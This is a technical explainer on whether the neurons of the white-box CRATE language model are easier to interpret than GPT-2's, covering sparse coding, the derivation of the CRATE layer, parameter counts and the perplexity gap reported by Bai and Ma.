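# Are the neurons of white-box language models easier to interpret than those of standard transformers?

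## Background: neurons, sparse coding and perplexity

A white-box language model is a neural network for predicting text whose designers first state an objective, then derive each layer as a step towards optimising it. Researchers developed standard transformers, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, through experiment instead, and their inner workings are hard to interpret. The main white-box example for language is CRATE (Coding RAte TransformEr), which builds sparse coding into every layer. Sparse coding represents each input with only a few active units, which gives some reason to hope that the individual units of such a model, its neurons, are easier to understand than those of a standard transformer.

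Bai and Ma (2024) tested that hope in *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models*. They trained CRATE models and matching versions of GPT-2, a transformer that OpenAI released in 2019, with one to twelve layers. They had other language models write an explanation of each neuron and scored how well the explanation predicted the neuron's activity. They published the work at the Conference on Parsimony and Learning in March 2025.

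The answer is a qualified yes. The neurons of CRATE, the white-box model, score higher on interpretability than GPT-2's at every depth from two layers up. At twelve layers, the largest size in the study, the lead is small on two of the three metrics. CRATE also predicts text less well than GPT-2.

### Inside a transformer layer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The model represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers (768 in the 12-layer GPT-2). This vector, usually called the residual stream, runs through the whole network, and every component takes it as input and adds its output back. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describes it as a shared communication channel.

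Each layer contains two components. Attention moves information between positions in the text, so that the vector for "bank" can pick up the fact that "river" came just before it. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each position separately. If h is the residual stream on its way into a layer, and we leave out some rescaling steps, the layer computes:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′), where MLP(h′) = W₂ σ(W₁h′ + b₁) + b₂

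The matrix W₁ expands the vector, from 768 numbers to 3,072 in this GPT-2. The function σ then acts on each number separately. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. The matrix W₂ then reduces the result to 768 numbers.

An MLP neuron is one of the 3,072 numbers that σ outputs. A neuron's activation is its value on a given token, and the neuron "fires" when that value is high. CRATE replaces the MLP with the ISTA block (named after the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm), which computes a sparse code of the same width. CRATE's neurons are the entries of that code, and Bai and Ma compare them with the MLP neurons of GPT-2.

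These numbers are a better place to look for meaning than the 768 numbers of the residual stream, because σ acts on each coordinate of the MLP's hidden layer separately. You could rotate the residual stream, adjust the matrices to match, and the model would compute the same thing, but rotating the hidden layer would change the result. Barez and colleagues describe the hidden layer's coordinates as a privileged basis. This makes it possible for a single neuron to stand for something, but doesn't guarantee it.

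### Why one neuron often answers to several things

Ideally, a neuron is monosemantic, meaning it responds to a single concept. For example, its activation might be high on the word "blue" and near zero everywhere else, and raising its activation might push the model's output towards blue things. Many neurons are instead polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, so no short description of them will be right. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

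Barez and colleagues define the term more strictly. They also require that changing the neuron's activation changes the model's behaviour on both of the unrelated concepts. The interpretation scores that Bai and Ma use concern only when a neuron fires, so they don't measure how its firing affects the output.

The most popular explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues studied it in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) with tiny networks and synthetic data, and one of their examples packs five concepts into two dimensions. Only two directions in a plane can be at right angles to each other, so the five have to overlap. If they are spread evenly, 72 degrees apart, a concept present at strength 1 adds about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) to the reading for each of its neighbours. This interference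 would make the readings unreliable if all five concepts were present at once, but rare concepts seldom occur together. That is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, names sparsity as the condition that makes the arrangement workable. The neurons are still harder to interpret, because with five directions and two axes, each axis picks up several concepts.

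Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) treats it as a possible cause of some polysemantic neurons, not as another word for them. Barez and colleagues point to work by Lecomte and others in which polysemantic neurons appear even though the network has enough neurons to give every concept its own. If polysemantic neurons have several causes, CRATE may help only a little, even if its design removes one of them.

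### Sparse coding in numbers

Sparse coding is an older idea from neuroscience and signal processing, and it offers a way to take such mixtures apart. Given a vector h, the aim is to find a dictionary D, which is a set of directions, and a code z, with one number per direction, so that

h ≈ Dz, with most entries of z equal to zero.

The dictionary usually holds more directions than h has dimensions.

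A layer with two neurons might have a dictionary of three directions: (1, 0) for citations, (0, 1) for dialogue and (0.6, 0.8) for Korean text. Suppose the neurons' activations on a Korean passage are 3 and 4. The first neuron also fires on citations and the second on dialogue, so anyone who studies them one at a time will conclude that both are polysemantic. The vector (3, 4) can be rebuilt exactly from 3 units of "citations" plus 4 units of "dialogue", which gives the code (3, 4, 0), or from 5 units of "Korean text", which gives (0, 0, 5). Sparse coding selects the second code because it uses only one direction, and that code also makes sense to a human reader because the passage is Korean.

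Counting the nonzero entries of z directly causes trouble in training, because the count gives no gradient to follow. The standard workaround is to penalise the sum of the absolute values of the code, and minimise

‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where λ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy. In the example, (3, 4, 0) incurs a penalty of 7λ and (0, 0, 5) only 5λ, so the penalty points to the right code. It has a side effect, though. With λ = 1 the best code is actually (0, 0, 4.5): cutting the last entry by 0.5 saves 0.5 in penalty and adds only 0.25 in squared error. The rebuilt vector is then (2.7, 3.6) instead of (3, 4). Barez and colleagues call this shrinkage. It's one reason why a sparse description of a network's activations tends to be a slightly wrong one.

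### Adding sparsity afterwards or building it in

The more common approach leaves the language model alone and adds sparse coding after training. The tool for this is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network with one wide hidden layer. Researchers run text through the finished model, record the activations at some point inside it, and train the SAE to reproduce them while keeping few hidden units active. For an activation vector x, the SAE of Bricken and colleagues computes

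f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ), and then x ≈ W_d f + b_d

The columns of W_d are the dictionary and f is the code. The SAE's hidden units are called features, to distinguish them from the model's neurons. Classical dictionary methods solve a new optimisation problem for every vector, which is too slow for language models. The SAE instead learns to approximate the code in a single pass.

Bricken and colleagues applied this to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion recorded activation vectors, and focused on one with 4,096. Many of the features were much easier to describe than the neurons they came from. However, an SAE is separate from the model. A model such as GPT-2 still computes with its original neurons, and the features only approximate their activations.

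CRATE builds sparse coding into the model itself. Each time the model runs, the ISTA block takes a couple of steps of a sparse coding algorithm, and the next layer's input is computed from the resulting code. Researchers don't have to train a second network, and there is no reconstruction error between the code they study and the code the model uses. However, the sparse coding constraint is present throughout training, where it can interfere with predicting text. By contrast, a poor SAE doesn't make GPT-2 any worse unless someone puts the SAE's output back into the model.

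### Loss and perplexity

Loss and perplexity measure how well a model predicts text, and lower is better for both. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Its unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss.

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.8 to the correct next token at four positions in a text. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 2.30 and 0.22, and their average, the loss, is 1.15 nats. The perplexity is e^1.15, or about 3.2, which means the model was roughly as uncertain as if it had been choosing evenly between 3.2 tokens at each position. CRATE and GPT-2 share a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so their losses are directly comparable. A model that guessed evenly among all of these tokens would have a loss of 10.8.

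Differences in loss become ratios in perplexity:

perplexity of A ÷ perplexity of B = e^(loss of A − loss of B)

A loss gap of 0.1 nats multiplies perplexity by about 1.105, whatever the starting loss. Perplexity rises from 20.1 to 22.2 when the loss goes from 3.0 to 3.1, and from 7.4 to 8.2 when the loss goes from 2.0 to 2.1. The absolute increases differ, so the ratio is the better number to quote. A gap that looks tiny on a loss curve can be noticeable in perplexity, since a gap of 0.5 nats multiplies perplexity by about 1.65.

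The best argument against building sparsity into a model also rests on loss. Before they turned to SAEs, Bricken and colleagues tried training sparse models, including some in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, but they still found polysemantic neurons. They explain this with a toy model that has a single neuron, either on or off, and four equally common contexts A, B, C and D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token with certainty but has to split its probability evenly between three tokens in the other contexts, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training will favour the polysemantic neuron because it gives the lower loss.

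CRATE is also trained on next-token prediction, so the same pressure applies to it. The ISTA block fixes how the model computes a code, but the training loss still shapes the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues concluded that no change of architecture will produce a *fully* monosemantic language model. This leaves room for an architecture whose neurons are more readable than GPT-2's on average, and Bai and Ma's argument requires only that.

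### What "white-box" does and does not claim

The term "white-box" has two meanings. In work on auditing, it refers to access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines white-box access as full access to a system, including its weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune it. Anyone with a copy of GPT-2 on their own computer has white-box access to it.

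*White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (Yu, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) calls a network white-box if the motivation and structure of each layer are well understood, in the sense that the layer approximates a small improvement of some objective. It describes its own architecture, CRATE, as "mathematically fully interpretable". This claim is about the purpose of each layer and does not extend to what the model learned. The derivation explains why a layer should compute a sparse code, but not whether a given entry, or neuron, in that code stands for anything, such as Korean text. To find that out, someone has to look at when the neuron fires, as with GPT-2.

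Even the claim about the layers is less secure than the phrase suggests. Hu, Zou and Xu (2024), in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, tested whether CRATE's layers do what the theory says. The attention step is supposed to compress the token vectors, but its derivation drops a term from the gradient. In a toy run with twelve attention-only layers and random inputs, every layer expanded the vectors instead. Complete layers behaved better. In untrained image models, the overall objective improved through roughly the first nine layers and then got worse. Training made it worse at almost every layer. Hu and colleagues also object that the working version of CRATE replaces one of the derived matrices with a freely learned one, which improves performance but weakens the mathematical justification. Most of this criticism concerns attention, whereas CRATE's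 neurons are in the ISTA block, so it weakens the theory more than the prospect of readable neurons.

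## Building the white-box model: the CRATE layer

Like a GPT-2 layer, a CRATE layer has an attention block followed by a block that contains the neurons. Yu and colleagues derive both blocks from a single objective, sparse rate reduction, and Bai and Ma adapt the result to text. The block with the neurons stays fairly close to its derivation, but the attention block doesn't.

### The objective

Write the residual stream vectors of N tokens side by side, as the columns of a matrix H with d rows (d is 768 in CRATE-12L). The aim is to maximise

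R(H) − Rᶜ(H | U) − λ‖H‖₀

R(H) is the coding rate. It estimates how much information you would need to store all N vectors to within an error of ε, if you treated them as samples from one Gaussian distribution:

R(H) = ½ log det(I + (d/Nε²) HᵀH)

The determinant measures volume, so R is high when the vectors point in many directions and low when they bunch together.

Rᶜ(H | U) is the storage cost under a more detailed model of the data. Yu and colleagues assume that each token vector lies near one of K subspaces, which are flat slices through the origin such as lines or planes. The matrix Uₖ holds p perpendicular unit vectors that span the k-th subspace, and UₖᵀH gives the coordinates of the tokens inside it. Adding up the cost over all the subspaces gives

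Rᶜ(H | U) = Σₖ ½ log det(I + (p/Nε²)(UₖᵀH)ᵀ(UₖᵀH))

CRATE-12L has 12 subspaces of 64 dimensions each, one per attention head. The last term of the objective, ‖H‖₀, counts the nonzero entries of H, and λ sets the weight of this count.

An example with two tokens in a plane shows what the first two terms do. Let the subspaces be the two axes and set ε to 1. If the tokens are (1, 0) and (0, 1), then R is 0.69 and Rᶜ is 0.41, a difference of 0.29. If both tokens are at (1, 0), R falls to 0.55 and Rᶜ to 0.35, and the difference falls to 0.20. The objective therefore favours tokens that spread out over different subspaces over tokens that collapse onto one point.

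However, the difference between R and Rᶜ does not depend on the coordinate axes, because rotating the tokens and the subspaces together changes neither rate. Yu and colleagues therefore add the sparsity term, which counts nonzero entries and so does depend on the axes. Only this term, of the three, distinguishes individual coordinates from other directions, so any argument that the neurons are readable has to rely on it.

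Optimising the whole expression at once would take too much computation, so Yu and colleagues split the work over the layers, an approach known as unrolled optimisation. In each layer, the attention block takes a small step that lowers Rᶜ, and then the ISTA block takes a small step that lowers λ‖H‖₀ − R(H). Every layer has its own subspaces and its own dictionary, which the model learns from data by ordinary backpropagation.

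### Attention as a gradient step

To lower Rᶜ, the layer should move H a short way against the gradient of Rᶜ. With β = p/(Nε²), that gradient is

∇Rᶜ = β Σₖ Uₖ(UₖᵀH)(I + β(UₖᵀH)ᵀ(UₖᵀH))⁻¹

The inverse at the end is the problem, because every layer would have to invert one large matrix per subspace. Yu and colleagues replace it with the approximation (I + A)⁻¹ ≈ I − A, which is accurate when A is small. (For the number 0.1, the exact inverse is 0.909 and the approximation gives 0.9. For the number 1, the exact inverse is 0.5 and the approximation gives 0.) The gradient then splits into two parts:

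∇Rᶜ ≈ β Σₖ UₖUₖᵀH − β² Σₖ Uₖ(UₖᵀH)(UₖᵀH)ᵀ(UₖᵀH)

If the subspaces are perpendicular and together fill the whole space, the first part is βH, and a step against it shrinks every vector slightly. The second part resembles attention because it mixes tokens using their similarities to one another. The product (UₖᵀH)ᵀ(UₖᵀH) is a table of these similarities for every pair of tokens after projection onto subspace k.

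One more change completes the block. Tokens from unrelated subspaces shouldn't influence each other, so Yu and colleagues pass the similarities through a softmax, which turns each token's similarities into positive weights that add up to 1. Up to a constant factor, the result is multi-head subspace self-attention, or MSSA:

MSSA(H) = Σₖ Uₖ(UₖᵀH) softmax((UₖᵀH)ᵀ(UₖᵀH))

With a step size of κ, the whole update is (1 − βκ)H + βκ MSSA(H). Each token shrinks a little and moves towards a weighted average of the tokens that resemble it.

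Standard attention multiplies each token by three separately learned matrices. The query and key matrices determine how strongly one token attends to another, and the value matrix determines what information it picks up. MSSA uses Uₖᵀ for all three because they come from the same projection onto the subspace. Yu and colleagues point out that Geoffrey Hinton had suggested making the three matrices equal in 2021, for other reasons.

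Sharing one matrix restricts what a head can compute. Before masking, token A's similarity to token B equals B's similarity to A, whereas in GPT-2 a verb can attend strongly to its subject without the reverse being true. A token's similarity to itself is the squared length of its projection, and no other token with a projection of the same length can exceed that. A CRATE head therefore has a built-in tendency to attend to the current token.

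### Sparse coding as a layer

The second step should lower λ‖H‖₀ − R(H). The gradient of R contains another matrix inverse, which Yu and colleagues avoid by assuming a square dictionary D whose columns are nearly perpendicular unit vectors, so that DᵀD ≈ I. If a new set of vectors Z satisfies H = DZ, then HᵀH = ZᵀDᵀDZ ≈ ZᵀZ, so Z and H have about the same coding rate. The layer can then drop R and find the sparsest Z that rebuilds H.

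From here the derivation follows the standard route of sparse coding, with a penalty on absolute values instead of a count. Statisticians call the resulting problem the LASSO. For a single token h with code z, it is to minimise

½‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, with every entry of z at least zero.

The factor of ½ is a convention, but including it makes the same λ shrink the code twice as much. The first CRATE paper leaves it out, and Yu and colleagues include it in the longer version. They ban negative entries in the code because they interpret each entry as the extent to which a dictionary direction is present, and because the ban gave better results in image classification.

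The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) solves this problem by repeating one update:

z ← ReLU(z + ηDᵀ(h − Dz) − ηλ)

The difference h − Dz is the part of the token that the current code doesn't capture. Multiplying it by Dᵀ measures how strongly each dictionary column is present in it, and the step size η determines how much of the result to add to the code. The algorithm then subtracts ηλ from every entry, and ReLU sets negative entries to zero. An entry stays positive only if its column continues to account for enough of the token to offset the subtraction.

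In the original CRATE, which Yu and colleagues built for images, each layer performs this update once, starting from z = h. It can start there because the dictionary is square, so the code has as many entries as the token vector. The layer outputs the updated code.

### What changes for text

Bai and Ma list two changes to the blocks, a causal mask and a wider ISTA block. The mask, which is standard for next-token prediction, sets the similarity between a token and any later token to minus infinity before the softmax, so the later token gets a weight of zero. The model also needs new input and output layers. Each token's first vector is the sum of one learned vector for the token and another for its position, and a final matrix turns the last layer's output into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

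Widening the ISTA block changes the layer more. Bai and Ma want as many neurons in CRATE as in GPT-2, so they give the dictionary 4d columns, which is 3,072 when d is 768. The code is now four times as long as the token vector, so the algorithm can no longer start from the token itself. It starts from zero and takes two steps, and the dictionary then converts the code back to d numbers:

z₁ = ReLU(ηDᵀh − ηλ)

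z₂ = ReLU(z₁ + ηDᵀ(h − Dz₁) − ηλ)

output = Dz₂

η and λ stay fixed at 0.1 throughout training. Bai and Ma chose two steps to limit computation. The neurons they later score are the entries of z₂.

The first step is an ordinary neural network layer, with weights ηDᵀ and a bias of −0.01 on every neuron. If the block stopped there, it would be an MLP whose second matrix is the transpose of its first, apart from the factor η. Any sparse coding therefore has to come from the second step. In GPT-2, each neuron's activation depends only on the input and that neuron's own weights, but CRATE's second step subtracts Dz₁, the part of the input that the active neurons already reconstruct. A neuron's activation therefore rises less if others with similar directions are active too, which could stop several neurons from responding to the same thing.

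Because CRATE uses the same dictionary D for input and output, a neuron that fires in response to a direction in its input also adds that same direction, a column of D, to the output. A GPT-2 neuron responds to one direction in the residual stream and writes a different one, and the two need not be related.

CRATE also moves the skip connection. GPT-2 adds the MLP's output to h, so information can pass from layer to layer without any neuron representing it. CRATE's ISTA block replaces h with its output, Dz₂, and its only skip connection is inside the block, where the second step carries z₁ forward unchanged. Everything the next layer receives about a token has therefore passed through the 3,072 neurons. This is attractive for interpretability because the code completely describes what the block passes on. However, the neurons also have to carry routine information that GPT-2 can leave in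 the residual stream, which may be one reason some neurons are hard to describe.

### Two steps on a small example

A dictionary with columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6) is enough to show what two steps can achieve. Let the input h be (1, 0). The first column matches the input exactly, so the third is redundant even though it overlaps with the input.

The dot products of the columns with the input are 1, 0 and 0.8. The first step multiplies these by 0.1, subtracts 0.01, and sets the negative entry to zero, which gives z₁ = (0.09, 0, 0.07). This code rebuilds the vector (0.146, 0.042), so the unexplained part of the input is (0.854, −0.042). Its dot products with the columns are 0.854, −0.042 and 0.658. The second step adds a tenth of each to z₁, subtracts 0.01, and again sets the negative entry to zero, which gives z₂ = (0.165, 0, 0.126).

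| | Code z | Rebuilt vector Dz | Value of ½‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0.500 |
| After one step | (0.090, 0, 0.070) | (0.146, 0.042) | 0.382 |
| After two steps | (0.165, 0, 0.126) | (0.266, 0.075) | 0.301 |
| Converged solution | (0.9, 0, 0) | (0.9, 0) | 0.095 |

The converged solution uses only the first neuron, whose value is 0.9 rather than 1 because the penalty shrinks it. Two steps cover about half the distance to the minimum and leave the redundant third neuron active at 76% of the first neuron's level, only slightly below the 78% after one step. Someone studying the third neuron would see it fire on an input that the first neuron can describe alone.

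Running the algorithm for longer would eventually fix this. The third neuron's activation rises to about 0.30 at step 12, then falls, reaching zero at step 109. With a step size of 0.5, reaching zero would take 21 steps.

This example doesn't prove that trained CRATE models have many redundant neurons. It uses a fixed dictionary with a large overlap between two columns, while a real model learns its dictionary by training through the two steps and may end up with columns for which two steps work well. Hu and colleagues trace this idea to *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, in which Gregor and LeCun turned ISTA into network layers in 2010. But CRATE's training loss contains no term for the LASSO problem, so training doesn't directly favor a dictionary that makes z₂ close to the sparsest code.

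### How much of the derivation survives in the code

Bai and Ma print code for both blocks in their appendix, and it differs from the derivation in several places, most of all in the attention block. In the formula, the matrices Uₖ that project tokens into the subspaces also map the result back, but the code maps it back with a separate learned matrix W and a bias. Yu and colleagues had already made this replacement because it sped up training considerably. The code also divides the similarities by the square root of the head dimension, as GPT-2 does, and doesn't force the columns of Uₖ to be perpendicular or have unit length. The derivation doesn't account for the causal mask either, since Rᶜ is a property of the whole set of tokens and the mask hides part of that set from each token.

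Yu and colleagues derive the update (1 − βκ)H + βκ MSSA(H), but define the finished layer as H + MSSA(H), without the factor 1 − βκ that shrinks H. Bai and Ma give both versions and describe the weighted one as what happens "in practice". Their listing covers only the inside of the attention block, so it doesn't show which version they trained.

The choice matters because the missing term provides most of the compression. Take a single token with one coordinate, h = 0.5, and set β to 1. The exact gradient of Rᶜ is h/(1 + h²) = 0.4, and the two-part approximation h − h³ gives 0.375. A step of size 0.1 moves h down to about 0.46 with either gradient. If you keep only −h³, the same step moves h up to about 0.51. Hu and colleagues give the general version of this argument, which explains why every layer in their attention-only test expanded the token vectors. They propose a variant of CRATE with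 a minus sign in front of the attention term, which restores the compression.

In the version people train, W is free, so even the sign of the update isn't fixed, and the model can learn to push tokens together or apart. Hu and colleagues also looked for a way to avoid the extra matrix. In image models, the version with Uₖ in both places performed worse than the one with W, but transposing the output matrix closed most of the gap without adding parameters. The gradient step doesn't give a transposed matrix either, though.

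The evidence on whether the blocks do their job in practice is mixed, and all of it comes from images. Yu and colleagues measured Rᶜ after each attention block and the share of nonzero entries after each ISTA block, averaged over 1,000 ImageNet samples. Both fell from layer to layer in most cases, and the blocks did this better after training than before. The learned subspaces were also roughly perpendicular to each other, especially in later layers. Hu and colleagues found that training made the objective as a whole worse on the smaller CIFAR datasets. This doesn't strictly contradict Yu and colleagues' results, because the objective includes R(H), which they did not measure. Hu and colleagues also found that the objective's value in a trained model correlated with how well the model generalised, more closely than several standard measures did, and that adding the objective to the training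 loss improved accuracy.

The ISTA block follows its derivation more closely. For any dictionary D, the implementation exactly computes two steps of ISTA on the non-negative LASSO problem. It departs slightly from the derivation by applying these steps to a layer-normalised copy of the token, which has been rescaled to a standard size, so the resulting sparse code represents the rescaled token rather than the original.

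The language version loses the link between the LASSO problem and the coding rate. That link depended on DᵀD ≈ I, which a dictionary with 3,072 columns in 768 dimensions can't satisfy, because at most 768 vectors can be mutually perpendicular in that space. The assumption could still hold approximately if each token used only a few columns and those columns were nearly perpendicular. Neither the code nor the training loss enforces this, and D starts out as random numbers.

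Layer normalisation also affects how much sparsity the penalty λ adds. At the start of training, the rescaled token has entries with a variance of 1, and the printed code gives each dictionary column a length of about 1.4. The dot product of a column and a token is then roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.4. The first step sets products below 0.1 to zero, which removes about 53% of the entries, compared with 50% for ReLU with no penalty. Nearly all the sparsity at this stage therefore comes from ReLU, which many ordinary transformers also use. Training can change this balance by changing the dictionary, so the design alone doesn't determine how sparse the final codes are.

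The CRATE layer as a whole is therefore not strictly derived from the theory. The theory explains why attention uses one matrix where GPT-2 uses three, and why the neuron block uses a dictionary and its transpose, but it doesn't establish that a trained layer improves the sparse rate reduction. For the question of whether neurons are readable, it is enough that each CRATE neuron is an entry in a partly converged sparse code, computed by a known algorithm.

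### Parameters and multiplications

Sharing matrices makes CRATE smaller than GPT-2. A GPT-2 layer has four d × d matrices in its attention block (query, key, value and output) and two matrices of size 4d² in its MLP, or 12d² parameters in total. A CRATE layer has two d × d matrices in its attention block and one dictionary of size 4d², or 6d² parameters. Bai and Ma say that CRATE's attention uses a third of the parameters of standard attention, but they leave out the output matrix, and the fraction is half when it is included.

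| Per layer, in units of d² | CRATE | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 2 | 4 |
| Weights in the neuron block | 4 | 8 |
| All weights | 6 | 12 |
| Multiplications by weights per token, as coded | 22 | 12 |
| The same without a repeated product | 18 | 12 |

At 12 layers and d = 768, this comes to 42.5 million weights in CRATE's layers and 84.9 million in GPT-2's. Both models also have a vector of 768 numbers for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, which adds 38.6 million. The sums are close to the totals that Bai and Ma report, 81.2 million for CRATE-12L and 123.6 million for GPT-2-12L. They match only if the token embedding and the output head share one matrix, as in GPT-2, although the paper writes them as two. CRATE-12L is thus about two thirds the size of GPT-2-12L overall, but half the size without the embeddings.

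In the smallest models, nearly all the parameters are in the embeddings, so the totals are almost equal. With one layer and d = 128, CRATE has 6.54 million parameters and GPT-2 has 6.64 million, even though CRATE's layer has half the weights. Bai and Ma report 55.9 million parameters for CRATE-6L, which looks wrong because the same arithmetic gives 59.8 million. Their figure for GPT-2-6L, 81.1 million, matches the arithmetic.

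A CRATE layer has fewer parameters than a GPT-2 layer but needs more computation, because the ISTA block uses its dictionary several times for each token. The two steps and the output require four products with D or its transpose: Dᵀh, Dz₁, Dᵀ(Dz₁) and Dz₂. The printed code computes Dᵀh twice, which makes five. Each product takes 4d² multiplications, so the block needs 20d², compared with 8d² for GPT-2's MLP. Adding the attention matrices gives 22d² for a CRATE layer and 12d² for a GPT-2 layer. Storing the repeated product would reduce CRATE's total to 18d², still 50% more than GPT-2's. Skipping the zeros in the sparse code could save some of this computation, but the printed code uses ordinary dense matrix products.

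Both models also use the same number of multiplications to compare and mix tokens, about 2.7d² per token per layer with a context of 1,024 tokens, and the same 38.6 million for the output head. In total, CRATE-12L as coded needs about 213 million multiplications per token, and GPT-2-12L needs about 142 million. A GPT-2 of the same width with 20 layers would need about as many as CRATE-12L.

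## Training matched pairs and measuring the perplexity lost

To compare the neurons of two architectures, you need models that differ in as little else as possible. Bai and Ma trained a GPT-2 to match each CRATE model, with the same depth, widths, tokenizer and data. These pairs also show how much predictive ability the white-box design loses. At the three sizes where exact losses are available for both models, CRATE's perplexity is 26% to 42% higher than GPT-2's.

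### The training runs

There are five pairs, with 1, 2, 3, 6 and 12 layers. The models with up to three layers have the same dimensions as Bricken and colleagues' small transformer, with a residual stream of 128 numbers, four attention heads and 512 neurons per layer. The two larger sizes have a residual stream of 768 numbers, 12 heads and 3,072 neurons per layer, and the 12-layer size matches the smallest GPT-2 that OpenAI released. The six-layer models are therefore six times wider than the three-layer ones, as well as deeper.

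Bai and Ma trained all the models on the uncopyrighted Pile, a large and varied text collection with the copyrighted parts removed. They used the Adam optimiser and excerpts of 1,024 tokens. The models with up to six layers trained for 125,000 steps on batches of 768 excerpts, or 98 billion tokens. The 12-layer models trained for 600,000 steps on batches of 256, or 157 billion tokens. Bai and Ma round these totals to 100 and 160 billion. Training CRATE-12L took about four days on 32 A5000 graphics cards.

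These runs are very long for such small models. A common rule of thumb for using training compute efficiently is about 20 tokens per parameter, and CRATE-12L was trained on more than 1,900. With that much text, a model's size usually limits its loss more than the amount of data does, so the architecture with fewer parameters is at a disadvantage.

For the larger models, Bai and Ma followed the setup of nanoGPT, Andrej Karpathy's code for training models like GPT-2. They describe no separate tuning for CRATE. A setup developed on GPT-2 may not be the best one for a network with different layers, so it could account for part of any gap in perplexity.

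### How far CRATE falls behind

The losses below are Bai and Ma's, and the perplexities follow from them.

| Layers | CRATE loss | GPT-2 loss | Gap in nats | CRATE perplexity | GPT-2 perplexity | CRATE's excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.06 | 3.83 | 0.23 | 58.0 | 46.1 | 26% |
| 2 | 3.55 | 3.23 | 0.32 | 34.8 | 25.3 | 38% |
| 3 | 3.46 | 3.11 | 0.35 | 31.8 | 22.4 | 42% |
| 6 | chart only | chart only | – | – | – | – |
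| 12 | 2.29 | chart only | – | 9.9 | – | – |

The figure for CRATE-12L comes from a table in which Bai and Ma compare two stages of its training. The losses for GPT-2-12L and both six-layer models appear only as curves on charts. Reading a curve by eye isn't precise enough, because an error of 0.05 nats changes the perplexity ratio by about 5%. The study therefore gives no exact figure for the perplexity lost at 12 layers, the largest size it tested.

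The three complete pairs don't support Bai and Ma's description of CRATE's performance as "close to GPT-2 across all model sizes". The gap between the three-layer models is 0.35 nats, which means that GPT-2-3L typically gives the correct next token about 1.4 times the probability that CRATE-3L gives it. Adding a third layer to GPT-2 lowers its loss by 0.12 nats, only about a third of that gap, and CRATE with three layers predicts less well than GPT-2 with two.

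The phrase may reflect how the results look on a chart. CRATE's loss falls by 1.77 nats between one layer and twelve, and two curves 0.3 nats apart look close together on an axis that covers this range.

Bai and Ma also write that, after training on the full 160 billion tokens, CRATE performs comparably to GPT-2 on text from other collections, such as OpenWebText and WikiText, but the caption of the chart they cite for this mentions only CRATE's losses. In their conclusion, though, they acknowledge that CRATE is worse than GPT-2 at predicting the next token.

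The gap widens with each added layer, though by less the second time. This trend is not a reliable guide to the gap at 12 layers, because the three models are very small, nearly all their parameters are in the embeddings, and the 12-layer models also differ from them in width and training length.

### Fewer weights and slower convergence

A CRATE layer differs from a GPT-2 layer in several ways, any of which could raise the loss. Bai and Ma suspect that sparsity is the cause. Their two checks on alternative explanations concern the interpretation scores, and neither isolates the cause of the higher loss. The reported losses allow a few rough tests, starting with the effect of model size.

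A CRATE layer has half the weights of a GPT-2 layer, so a CRATE model needs twice as many layers to have the same number of weights outside the embeddings. The study happens to contain two pairs matched this way. In one of them, CRATE-2L has a loss of 3.55 and GPT-2-1L has a loss of 3.83, so CRATE's perplexity is 24% lower. But the extra layer gives CRATE a big advantage, because attention in a second layer can build on what the first layer computed. Going from one layer to two lowers GPT-2's own loss by 0.60 nats.

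A fairer test would compare GPT-2-2L with a four-layer CRATE, which Bai and Ma didn't train. CRATE's third layer lowered its loss by 0.09 nats. If a fourth layer lowered it by no more than that, CRATE-4L's loss would be 3.37 or higher. That is at least 0.14 nats above GPT-2-2L's loss, or 15% in perplexity, even though the two models would have the same number of layer weights and CRATE would be twice as deep. This extrapolation from three tiny models is weak evidence, but it suggests that size explains only part of the gap.

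The other pair with the same number of weights, CRATE-12L and GPT-2-6L, would be much more informative if GPT-2-6L's loss were reported, because both models are wide and neither is limited to a single layer. The two trained for different lengths of time, but they could still be compared. CRATE-12L's loss was 2.38 after 79 billion tokens and 2.29 after 158 billion, so it was probably between those values at 98 billion, where GPT-2-6L stopped. GPT-2-6L's loss would therefore help considerably in showing whether CRATE is worse for its size. Even if CRATE had the lower loss, it would be using more than twice as much computation per token.

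CRATE-12L's slow convergence may also contribute. Bai and Ma report that its loss was still falling at the end of training, while GPT-2-12L's had nearly levelled off. The second half of CRATE-12L's run lowered its loss by 0.09 nats, reducing perplexity by about 9%, so more training would probably narrow the gap.

More training data is unlikely to close a large gap at a reasonable cost, though. Suppose the gap at 12 layers were 0.35 nats, as it is at three, and every doubling of the data lowered CRATE's loss by another 0.09 nats while GPT-2's stayed the same. CRATE would need almost four doublings to catch up, or about 2.3 trillion tokens. In practice, each doubling tends to help less than the one before. Part of the 0.09 may not come from the extra text, since most training recipes lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which reduces the loss by itself.

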